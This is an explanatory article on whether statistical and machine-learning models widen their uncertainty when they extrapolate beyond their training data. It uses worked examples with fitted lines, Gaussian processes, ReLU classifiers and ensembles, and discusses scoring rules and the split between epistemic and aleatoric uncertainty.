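# Whether AI models become less certain when they extrapolate beyond their training data

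## What it means for a model to become less certain outside its training data

A predictive model learns a relationship from examples and applies it to new cases. Its training distribution is the range and mix of those examples, and a case unlike them is out-of-distribution. Extrapolation means predicting for inputs or outcomes beyond the range of the training data, such as a flood higher than any on record or a month later than the last one in the archive. Nearly every model still returns an answer in these cases, because the arithmetic that turns inputs into outputs runs on any input. The answer may or may not come with a wider range or a lower probability, which would tell a reader to trust it less.

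People who act on a model's estimates need to know when the model is less certain. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. A doctor would probably make different decisions about further testing for a patient with a 30% chance of disease than for one with a 0.1% chance, even though the system would classify neither scan as likely diseased. If the system was trained on one hospital's scans and a second hospital with different equipment starts using it, the percentages will look as precise as before. Rudner and Toner point out that there is no guarantee such percentages will remain reliable on data that differ meaningfully from the training data, and that researchers had studied this much less than accuracy on unfamiliar data.

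Much of the research on changed conditions deals with a milder problem than extrapolation. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the usual methods require some data from the new conditions, assume that new cases fall inside the range of the training data, or assume a causal structure. In extrapolation, only the training data are available and the test point lies far from them, which violates the assumptions behind standard learning theory.

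### Magnitudes, times and regimes

A case can be unfamiliar because some quantity is larger or smaller than anything in the training data. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how arterial walls respond to stretching. At higher strains, the network followed the true response closely and gave meaningful prediction ranges. At very large strains, beyond the maximum used in training, its ranges became narrower than the tissue's real variability.

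A model can end up outside its training distribution because time has passed, even when every input looks ordinary. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty in a time-series forecast: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the historical data continues into the future. Forecasters generally account only for the random error. When the post's author and colleagues tested one common family of models on held-out data, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%.

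In an unfamiliar regime, a different mechanism operates. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then meets snow in Boston. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) fitted a simple formula to the temperature of an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. All 91 observations came from the early warming phase. The fit gave a peak temperature of 19.42 with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the true peak was 12.17. It gave the time of the peak as 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.47, but the true time was 2.24. The errors in temperature and time were about five and six times their stated standard deviations, respectively.

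These categories overlap because a large enough magnitude can bring in a new mechanism. In another of O'Hagan's examples, a machine's output is proportional to effort at low effort but falls short at high effort because of friction. The distinction is still useful in practice because a method that widens its uncertainty ranges with distance from the training inputs can respond to an unfamiliar magnitude, but not to a change in the underlying process when the inputs stay ordinary.

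### Stating uncertainty and grading it

A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible answers. It can be used to calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If a model's 90% intervals contain 60% of outcomes, the model is overconfident. Calibration is the more general agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how narrow, and so how informative, a forecast is.

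A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compare forecasters in a simulated climate where the expected value changes from day to day with variance 1, and each day's outcome varies around that value, also with variance 1. One forecaster knows each day's expected value and can give a 90% interval about 3.3 units wide. Another knows only the long-run record and gives the same interval every day, about 4.7 units wide. Both intervals cover 90% of outcomes, but only the narrower one is much use for predicting a particular day. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should maximise sharpness, which means making predictions as narrow as possible, while staying calibrated.

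Average coverage can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process whose variability changes over time and compared three methods for making a 95% interval. All three methods produced intervals that contained the outcome very nearly 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average made them narrow by shrinking them to a single point when the outcome was most variable. Out-of-distribution cases are often a small part of a test set, so overall coverage can be good even when coverage on those cases is terrible.

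A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimises on average by reporting its true beliefs. The one for intervals is the interval score, or Winkler score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, it is

$$\text{score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside})$$

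and lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, read the width as a measure of sharpness and the rest as a penalty for misses, which grows with the nominal level. Take two 90% intervals for the same quantity, one from 40 to 60 and one from 30 to 70. Here α is 0.1, so each unit of miss costs 20 points. If the outcome is 55, the narrow interval scores 20 and the wide one 40. If the outcome is 63, the narrow interval scores 20 + 20 × 3 = 80 and the wide one still scores 40. The narrow interval loses its advantage as soon as it misses by more than one unit.

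Proper scores can rank methods differently when outcomes fall far out in the tails, as they tend to under extrapolation. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts against a hypothetical count of 190. The first forecast has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the second has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, is slightly better for the first forecast. A weighted average of interval scores at several levels is better for the second (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because that forecast was closer to the outcome. Someone planning hospital beds would probably prefer the closer forecast.

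Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which more data would not remove. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, classify doubt about whether a model still applies in a new domain as epistemic. They add that whether an uncertainty estimate rises there depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for test data that resemble the training data.

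### A straight line through eleven points

The smallest example that shows the difficulty is a fitted line. Take 11 measurements, one at each whole number x from 0 to 10, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The textbook variance for a new measurement, which Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* derives, is

$$\text{noise variance} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}\right)$$

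where n is 11, the mean of the x values is 5, and Sxx, the sum of their squared distances from that mean, is 110. The 1 stands for the noise in the new measurement itself. The 1/n reflects doubt about the height of the line, and the last term reflects doubt about its slope, which matters more the further out one goes. Taking square roots gives a predictive standard deviation of about 1.04 at x = 5, 1.77 at x = 20 and 9.1 at x = 100. The 95% interval is about 4 units wide in the middle of the data and about 36 units wide at x = 100.

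Linear regression does become less certain when it extrapolates. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) applies this to the relation between the mass of a galaxy's central black hole and the spread of velocities in that galaxy, and concludes that astronomers should be more cautious about galaxies with velocity spreads far from the training sample. How noticeably the uncertainty grows depends on the type of interval. In Penn State's example, a line relates skin cancer deaths to latitude across 49 US states. The 95% interval for the average death rate widens from 11 deaths per 10 million people at 40 degrees north, close to the mean latitude, to 29.9 at 28 degrees. The prediction interval for a single place widens only from about 78 to 82, because most of its width comes from variation between places rather than uncertainty about the line.

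The opposite confusion occurs in forecasts of AI performance, which researchers make by fitting curves, known as scaling laws, to the results of smaller training runs and extending them to larger ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that if researchers refit the curve to resampled data and measure how much it varies, they will understate the uncertainty of a new result, because individual results also scatter around the curve.

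Now suppose that the true relationship bends slightly and is x + 0.02x². A straight line fitted to the 11 points comes out, on average, as 1.2x − 0.3. Between x = 0 and x = 10 the line and the true curve never differ by more than 0.3, less than a third of the noise. An analyst who suspected a bend and added a squared term would estimate its coefficient with a standard error of 0.034, larger than the true value of 0.02. A conventional significance test would detect the bend in about one data set in eleven. Outside the data, the same bend takes over:

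| x | Average fitted line | True curve | Miss | Predictive standard deviation | Miss in standard deviations | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 95% |
| 20 | 23.7 | 28 | 4.3 | 1.77 | 2.4 | 32% |
| 100 | 119.7 | 300 | 180.3 | 9.1 | 20 | 0% |

The interval at x = 100 is nearly nine times as wide as the interval at x = 5, but it is still far too narrow. The formula accounts for uncertainty about which straight line is right, but it assumes that the relationship remains linear outside the data. Penn State says the formula is for x values within the range of the data and for relationships that are linear. Statisticians use the term misspecification when no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the true relationship.

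More data from the same range can make a model more overconfident. With 100 measurements at each of the 11 positions, the predictive standard deviation at x = 100 falls to about 1.35, but the prediction is still off by 180, which is now more than 130 standard deviations. O'Hagan found the same pattern with the machine that loses output to friction, whose true conversion rate is 0.65. A straight-line fit to 11 observations gave 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, and 91 observations over the same range gave 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate barely changed, but its error grew from three standard deviations to nearly seven. The 1,100 measurements in the first example would also make the bend in the curve easy to detect, so extra data do help an analyst who checks the shape.

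One could instead allow for a bend from the start by fitting a parabola to the original 11 points. Its predictive standard deviation at x = 100 is about 308, and the true value is well inside its 95% interval. If the outcome is 300, the parabola's typical interval has an interval score of about 1,200, compared with about 6,500 for the line's (lower is better). But an interval some 1,200 units wide is of little use, and it depends on the assumption that the curve has no further kinks beyond x = 10. The 11 points are not enough to determine whether the right standard deviation is 9, 308 or something larger. O'Hagan got a similar result by adding a flexible error term to the machine model. The extrapolated intervals became wide, and O'Hagan cautions that they may still be too narrow without good prior knowledge of how the model fails outside the data.

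### Three tests for the evidence

Claims that a model "knows when it is extrapolating" conflate three questions: whether its uncertainty rises at all, whether it rises as fast as the error, and whether the user sees it. A model's uncertainty can rise more slowly than its error, or rise as fast without the user seeing it.

Tree-based models, which are widely used, do not become less certain as inputs move further beyond their training data. They divide the input range into regions and give one prediction, with one range, for each. Every input beyond the last division gets the outermost region's prediction and range, even as the true value keeps changing. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested this on buildings whose heating load rises with the area of glazing, holding back the highest glazing level from training. At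 that level, three tree-based methods had coverage of 0.02, meaning that their ranges contained about 2% of the true values. On data for yachts, whose resistance climbs steeply at high speed, every tree-based method had coverage of 0.00.

A harder standard is that uncertainty keeps pace with error, meaning that the error divided by the stated standard deviation stays near 1 as distance from the training data grows. In the fitted-line example, this ratio went from 0.2 to 20 for the bent curve. The engineering benchmark found a milder version of this problem in ensembles, sets of models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. The members disagreed more where they were wrong, but not by enough to match the error. Haußmann and colleagues compared four approaches on a one-dimensional curve. All four had coverage close to the nominal level inside the training range, but clearly departed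 from that level once the test included points outside the range. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) compared methods on learning a cubic curve from 40 points between −4 and 4 and predicting it from −8 to 8. One method gave good ranges between the training points, but its ranges further out failed to contain the outcomes.

Uncertainty can also rise too fast. A Gaussian process, a method whose intervals widen with distance from the data at a rate set by a chosen formula, covered every out-of-range point in one of the benchmark's data sets, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the target. Judged by coverage alone, this would be a success, so the evaluation must also measure sharpness. In the benchmark, the formula that did best on familiar data did not work well beyond them, because familiar data carry no information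 about how fast the intervals should widen.

Even a well-judged range doesn't help a user who never sees it or cannot interpret it. Rudner and Toner note that interface design, data visualisation and user training make a large difference to how useful uncertainty estimates are. Some models also have no way to report that an input is unsuitable. A classifier that reads handwritten zip codes must divide its probability among the ten digits, so if there is a squashed bug on the page, it still returns digits with scores that sum to one. Minitab, an older statistical program, can flag unusual inputs. In an example from Penn State, its prediction interval at 28 degrees north is barely wider than at 40 degrees, but the program prints an X beside it, with a note that the point is unusual compared with the data used to fit the line.

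## What theory predicts far from the training data

A fitted line's uncertainty intervals widen as it extrapolates, though not always by enough. Many neural network classifiers instead approach 100% confidence in a single class far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), one of the most widely used designs. In other models, uncertainty levels off at a maximum or predictions move towards a cautious answer. These differences depend on how each model extends the relationship it learned beyond its training data.

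### Why ReLU classifiers approach certainty

A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer of the network takes weighted sums and sends them through these units. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a single linear formula. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula for the class scores. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

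In the proof, any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, every class score is a straight-line function of distance. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to distance. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1.

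Take one input x and two classes, the first with a score of 2x + 1 and the second with a score of 0. The probability of the first class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x+1)}}$$

which is 73% at x = 0 and 95% at x = 1. At x = 10 it falls short of 100% by less than one part in a billion. If all the training examples lay between −2 and 2, the model would be far more confident at x = 10, where it has seen nothing, than at x = 1. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all scores by a constant, only delays this. Dividing by 10 brings the confidence at x = 10 down to 89%, but at x = 100 the model is again all but certain.

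The theorem describes the network's confidence, not its error. If the odds of the first class keep rising at this rate, near-certainty at x = 10 is correct. But the network would be just as confident if they didn't, because its confidence comes from extending the last linear piece.

The theorem requires the classes to have different slopes in the outermost regions, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie for the steepest slope. It also assumes that nothing inside the network caps the scores. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, does cap them. The gap between capped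 scores can still be large, and in the example a gap of 21 was enough for near-certainty.

The last condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness runs only from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested images anyway, multiplying the pixel values of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the results were no longer valid images, so the researchers then cut the pixel values back to the allowed range. In each of the four networks they tested, at least 98.7% of these images still received more than 95% confidence, which shows that networks can be overconfident even when inputs are bounded.

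### The ceiling of a Gaussian process

Hein and colleagues also proved that some classifiers become uncertain far from their training data. If a classifier's score for each class is a sum of functions that peak at training examples and fade to zero with distance, it gives every class nearly the same probability far from all the examples.

A Gaussian process applies a similar idea to numerical predictions. It begins with a prior, which gives the function's value at every input a normal distribution before any data arrive. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. With the popular squared-exponential kernel, the correlation is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in units of the kernel's length scale.

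Suppose that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and that there is one exact observation. Learning the value of a correlated normal variable multiplies the variance by one minus the squared correlation. At distance d from the observation, this leaves

$$\text{variance} = 1 - \exp(-d^2)$$

The variance is zero at the observation and rises with distance, but it can never exceed 1. Now let the observation be y = 0 at x = 0 and let the true relationship be y = x. The Gaussian process predicts 0 everywhere, so its miss equals the distance:

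| Distance | Variance | Standard deviation | Miss | Miss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |

Close to the data, the uncertainty grows roughly as fast as the error. By three length scales from the data, the uncertainty has stopped rising and the 95% interval no longer contains the true value. More observations near x = 0 would not improve the prediction at x = 10, because their correlation with the value there is practically zero and the prediction returns to the prior.

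A ceiling on the standard deviation does no harm if the quantity stays within the prior's scale, as a percentage might. If the true value keeps growing, it will eventually leave any interval of fixed width. Raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 10 only moves the failure in the example from a distance of about 2 to about 20. Analysts usually estimate the prior's scale from the training data, so it can be too small elsewhere. Adding a linear term to the kernel removes the ceiling and lets the standard deviation grow in proportion to distance. A true value that grows with the square of distance would eventually leave these widening intervals too.

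### Putting a limit on a classifier's confidence

A Bayesian treatment of a neural network replaces the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over plausible sets, and averages their predictions. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied a cheaper version that puts a normal distribution around the trained weights. For two classes, the average is then approximately what softmax would give for an adjusted score:

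$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} \times \text{variance of the score}}}$$

Far from the training data, the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance. Their ratio approaches a constant, so the confidence levels off below 100%.

In the example with score 2x + 1, suppose the slope of 2 has a standard deviation of 1 and the intercept is known exactly. The variance of the score is then x². The confidence is 93% at x = 1 and just over 96% at x = 10, and it settles at 96% further out. Very far away, every plausible slope gives near-certainty for one class or the other, so the confidence averaged over these slopes is the share of them that are positive, which is 97.7%. The formula's 96% is an approximation to that share.

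A limit below 100% can still be very high, depending on how uncertain the slope is. The limit in the example is 83% when the slope's standard deviation is 2 and 99.8% when it is 0.5. More training data from the same range would normally shrink the standard deviation and raise the limit towards 100%, as happened with the fitted line.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit exists for two-class ReLU networks, even if only the last layer is Bayesian. They then tested the last-layer version on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. Average confidence was between 98.8% and 100% for ordinary networks and between 50.6% and 67.5% for the last-layer Bayesian networks, where 50% means complete uncertainty. The improvement is large, but the researchers had tuned the method partly on random noise, so the test was fairly easy. The method also lowered confidence on images like those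 in the training data, from 99.9% to 79.4% for handwritten digits.

The proof does not extend to more than two classes, and experiments with more classes had mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on ten kinds of photograph, but left it at 99.9% for a network trained on the ten digits. An approximation that covered all the layers needed more computation but lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which gave confidence between 43% and 59% on the same kind of noise across four data sets. This is much better than near-certainty, but still far above the 10% that an even split among ten classes would give.

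Rashid and colleagues prevent certainty far from the training data without using a distribution over weights. They add one more class, meaning "none of these", so that a digit classifier, for example, can report that an image is not a digit. They compute this class's score from the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights. The ordinary scores grow at most in proportion to the features, so the extra score eventually exceeds them as the features grow. For ReLU networks, they proved that the extra class has the highest score far enough along almost any direction.

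The proof does not establish how far from the training data the extra class takes over. If the extra class in the running example has a score of 0.1x² − 5, it barely matters at x = 1, where the first class keeps its 95%. At x = 10 the first class scores 21 and the extra class 5, so the model is still practically certain of the first class. The extra class takes the lead only at about x = 23. If the training data ended at x = 2, a long stretch of unfamiliar inputs would have no protection. Rashid and colleagues handle unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data by training the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, so performance on those inputs depends on which images the collection contains.

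### Networks that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging pattern for ordinary networks on unfamiliar inputs. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often moved towards one constant answer. This answer was close to the "optimal constant solution", the best answer a network could give without using the input.

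That constant depends on how the network was trained. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards 10% for each. For a network that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, it is the overall average with a wide spread. Both are cautious answers. A network trained only to minimise squared error also drifts towards the average, but it gives no range, so a user would see an ordinary-looking number and no sign of uncertainty.

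Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with three training objectives. The new data included blurred and noisy images, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar the new data was, they trained a second, simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model told them apart, the closer the original network's predictions came to the constant.

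The review data are weaker evidence than the rest. The researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified, in order to make the change larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so some of the apparent drift may come from this selection.

The proposed explanation is that during training, each layer's weights come to respond mainly to the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input lines up poorly with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In networks for digits and small photographs, Kang and colleagues found that the signal in the later layers shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. They also found that the output of the bias terms alone was close to the optimal constant.

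They also report two exceptions. When they altered digit images specifically to fool the classifier, the internal signals became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled "impulse" noise moved them away, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus happen to contain a strong version of a feature that the network relies on.

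The drift can be useful if the constant answer is a safe one. Kang and colleagues set a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing at random gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. A network trained to predict these rewards therefore drifts towards abstaining, and theirs abstained more as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right label in its training data.

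### How both results can hold

The theorem and the drift concern different kinds of distance from the training data. The theorem describes an input that grows in size without limit while keeping its direction. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, the input's content changes but its size stays within normal bounds, and their mathematical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size.

The same network can be unsure about an unfamiliar image and almost certain about a scaled-up version of it. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every score by 100. Suppose an unfamiliar image lines up so poorly with the weights that the gap between two class scores is only 0.03. The network's confidence is then 51%, as the drift predicts. Multiplying the pixel values by 100 widens the gap to 3 and raises the confidence to 95%. Multiplying them by 1,000 widens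 the gap to 30 and raises the confidence to almost 100%.

The drift is therefore more reassuring for images than for inputs such as prices, concentrations or loads, whose values can go far beyond their training range. Even for images, it shows only whether uncertainty rises at all, the first of the three questions in the previous section. For example, a standard photograph network in the study by Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on familiar test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers. Its confidence fell, but 80% was still far too high because none of its ten classes was a house number.

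### What an assumption about the unseen region buys

Each of these models has a built-in rule for predicting beyond the training data. A ReLU network extends its last linear piece, and a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior. The training data cannot show which rule is right. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) states formally that the data determine the relationship between inputs and outputs only over the range of inputs they cover, and that any claim about it outside that range needs a further assumption.

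Researchers can extrapolate by making one of three kinds of assumptions. They can assume a formula that holds everywhere, such as a straight line. They can assume a general property, for example that the relationship always rises, repeats or stays smooth. Or they can rely on a mechanism, such as a physical law or a known causal structure.

Their own proposal relies on a general property. It assumes that the relationship is never more extreme outside the data than inside, as measured by its slope, its curvature or some higher derivative. If the chosen measure is slope, the method extrapolates from points inside the data using the steepest and shallowest slopes found there, then keeps the tightest resulting bounds.

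The bent curve from the previous section, x + 0.02x², shows how predictions far from the data depend on the assumptions behind them. Suppose we have enough measurements between x = 0 and x = 10 to know the curve exactly in that range. At x = 10 it has reached 12, and its slope has risen from 1 to 1.4. Its true values are 28 at x = 20 and 300 at x = 100.

| Assumption | Value at x = 20 | Value at x = 100 | Contains the truth? |
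|---|---|---|---|
| The best-fitting straight line continues | 23.7 | 119.7 | No |
| The slope stays between 1 and 1.4 | 22 to 26 | 102 to 138 | No |
| The curvature stays as it was | 28 | 300 | Yes |
| The slope is never steeper than 5, up or down | −38 to 62 | −438 to 462 | Yes |
| The curve never falls | 12 or more | 12 or more | Yes, with no upper limit |

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but those ranges are reliable only if the assumptions are true. Assuming constant curvature gives an exact answer here because the curve is a parabola and its curvature is known exactly. The weaker assumptions in the last two rows are safer, but their ranges are probably too wide for most decisions.

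Pfister and Bühlmann also turn their bounds into prediction intervals. If the upper and lower ends of the true interval both satisfy the assumption, their interval has at least its nominal coverage, even outside the data. It can be wider than necessary there, but with enough data it is no wider than usual inside the training range. They also suggest a warning score, equal to the gap between the bounds divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and advise caution when it exceeds 1. With noise of standard deviation 1 and the slope assumption, the bent curve has a score of 4 at x = 20 and 36 at x = 100. The bounds miss the true value at both points, but the scores are high enough that a user following this advice would still have been cautious about trusting a single prediction.

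Another advantage of the score over plain distance is that moving far along an input does not widen the bounds if that input has no effect on the outcome. For example, a patient's unusual postcode would not set off the warning if postcodes were irrelevant to the prediction.

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, try to use noise in the training data to learn about inputs outside its range. Models usually add noise to the outcome, as when an instrument misreads a result. They instead consider noise that changes the input before it affects the outcome. Suppose that patients are prescribed doses of up to 10 units, but the dose that reaches the bloodstream can be up to 2 units higher or lower. Some patients prescribed 10 units then respond to doses as high as 12, so their responses carry information about doses higher than any that were prescribed.

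A model that predicts only the average response discards this information. Engression instead fits the whole distribution of outcomes, using a proper scoring rule. Shen and Meinshausen proved that if the noise is added to the input before the relationship applies, and the relationship always rises or always falls, engression can recover it beyond the largest training input by up to the largest noise value, which is 12 units in the dose example. More noise therefore extends the range the method can recover, although noise usually makes estimates worse.

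The method can't extrapolate as far for the upper end of a prediction interval, the part of the forecast that matters most for uncertainty, as it can for the median. Suppose that response increases with dose and that the actual dose differs from the prescription by noise spread evenly between −2 and 2. The method is then guaranteed to recover the median response for prescriptions of up to 12. The upper end of a 95% interval depends on patients whose actual dose is 1.9 units above the prescription, so the guarantee for it covers only prescriptions of up to 10.1.

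Shen and Meinshausen tried engression on air-quality measurements, predicting one pollutant from another. They trained on the lowest quarter of the input values and predicted the rest. Ordinary networks trained from different starting points agreed inside the training range but disagreed widely beyond it. An ensemble of them would therefore have revealed the problem, but a single network would not. The engression models stayed close to the measurements for some distance past the boundary before diverging.

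If the noise enters after the relationship, the guarantee no longer holds. Shen and Meinshausen worked out that for a parabola observed at only two input values, engression with enough data settles on the straight line through the two average outcomes. For the bent curve observed at x = 5 and x = 10, that line predicts 25 at x = 20 and 129 at x = 100, while the true values are 28 and 300. The spread around the line is the same at x = 100 as at x = 10, so the forecast doesn't become less certain as it extrapolates.

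## Separating lack of knowledge from noise in the data

Lack of knowledge should grow as inputs move away from the training data, while noise in the outcome may grow, shrink or stay the same. Reporting a model's epistemic uncertainty separately would therefore warn users of extrapolation. A single confidence figure combines both. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, give the example of software that reads emotions from faces. If its confidence is low because people would also disagree about the expression, the software should report the ambiguity. If its confidence is low because the image is unlike the training images, it should reject the image or pass it to a person.

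The usual way to tell these cases apart is to compare several models. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the models to doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if several doctors all find a case too uncertain to diagnose, and epistemic if they give confident but contradictory diagnoses. The boundary between the two depends on what information the model has. If a model uses only price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month, the outcomes will look very noisy, but adding the location would explain some of that noise.

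### Two ways to divide the total

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no outcome it runs from 0 bits, when one answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. For an ensemble, it divides as follows:

$$\text{entropy of the average prediction} = \text{average entropy of the members} + \text{mutual information}$$

The average entropy serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information, which measures how far the members' predictions diverge from their average, serves as the epistemic part. Here are four ensembles of two members each, with entropies in bits:

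| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Variance divides in a similar way:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the members' variances} + \text{variance of the members' means}$$

If one ensemble member predicts 10 and the other 14, each with a standard deviation of 2, the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 4 and the total is 8. The variance formula also works for probabilities. For two members that predict 0.9 and 0.1, it gives an aleatoric variance of 0.09 and an epistemic variance of 0.16. The size of each part depends on the formula, since the epistemic share is 64% when calculated with variance and 53% with entropy.

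The straight line fitted to eleven points shows the split working as intended. Its aleatoric variance is 1 everywhere, while its epistemic variance rises from 0.09 at x = 5 to 82 at x = 100. That rise is still far too small if the true curve bends.

An ensemble can also completely fail to detect a lack of knowledge. Far from the data, two ReLU classifiers can both approach certainty in the same class. If both give it a probability of 0.99, the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, however wrong they are. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed causes a different error. If every network in an ensemble drifts towards 10% for each of ten classes, the total uncertainty is 3.3 bits, and the formula counts all of it as aleatoric. A user would conclude that the image was ambiguous, when the networks had learned nothing about images of that kind.

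### Conflict, ignorance and noisy outcomes

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, checked the entropy measures against properties that a measure of ignorance should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which is commonly represented by treating every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. In that case, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members give "yes" a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0, even though this narrows the possible probabilities to two. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

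They also argue that the measure should depend only on how far apart the predictions are. Mutual information also depends on where they lie. It is 0.03 bits for members at 0.4 and 0.6 but 0.06 bits for members at 0.75 and 0.95, although both pairs are 0.2 apart. A third objection, that mutual information can fail to rise when predictions spread out around the same average, doesn't hold under their own definition of a spread, because such a spread always lowers the members' average entropy and so raises the mutual information.

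For extrapolation, the aleatoric part is the bigger worry, because it is the model's estimate of the noise, and outside the training data that estimate is itself an extrapolation. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. The noise in the data stayed the same, but in three out of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as they added examples, so it had counted some of the models' lack of knowledge as noise.

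Variance avoids some of these problems, and *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring the variance of each class's probability separately. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that this measure almost vanishes for rare classes. If the average probability of a disease is 1%, the variance cannot exceed 0.01, however strongly the ensemble's members disagree. To correct for this, they divide the variance by twice the average probability. The corrected measure detected unfamiliar images, both clinical and other kinds, better than the other measures they compared. They also found that how they generated the ensemble's members mattered at least as much as the formula.

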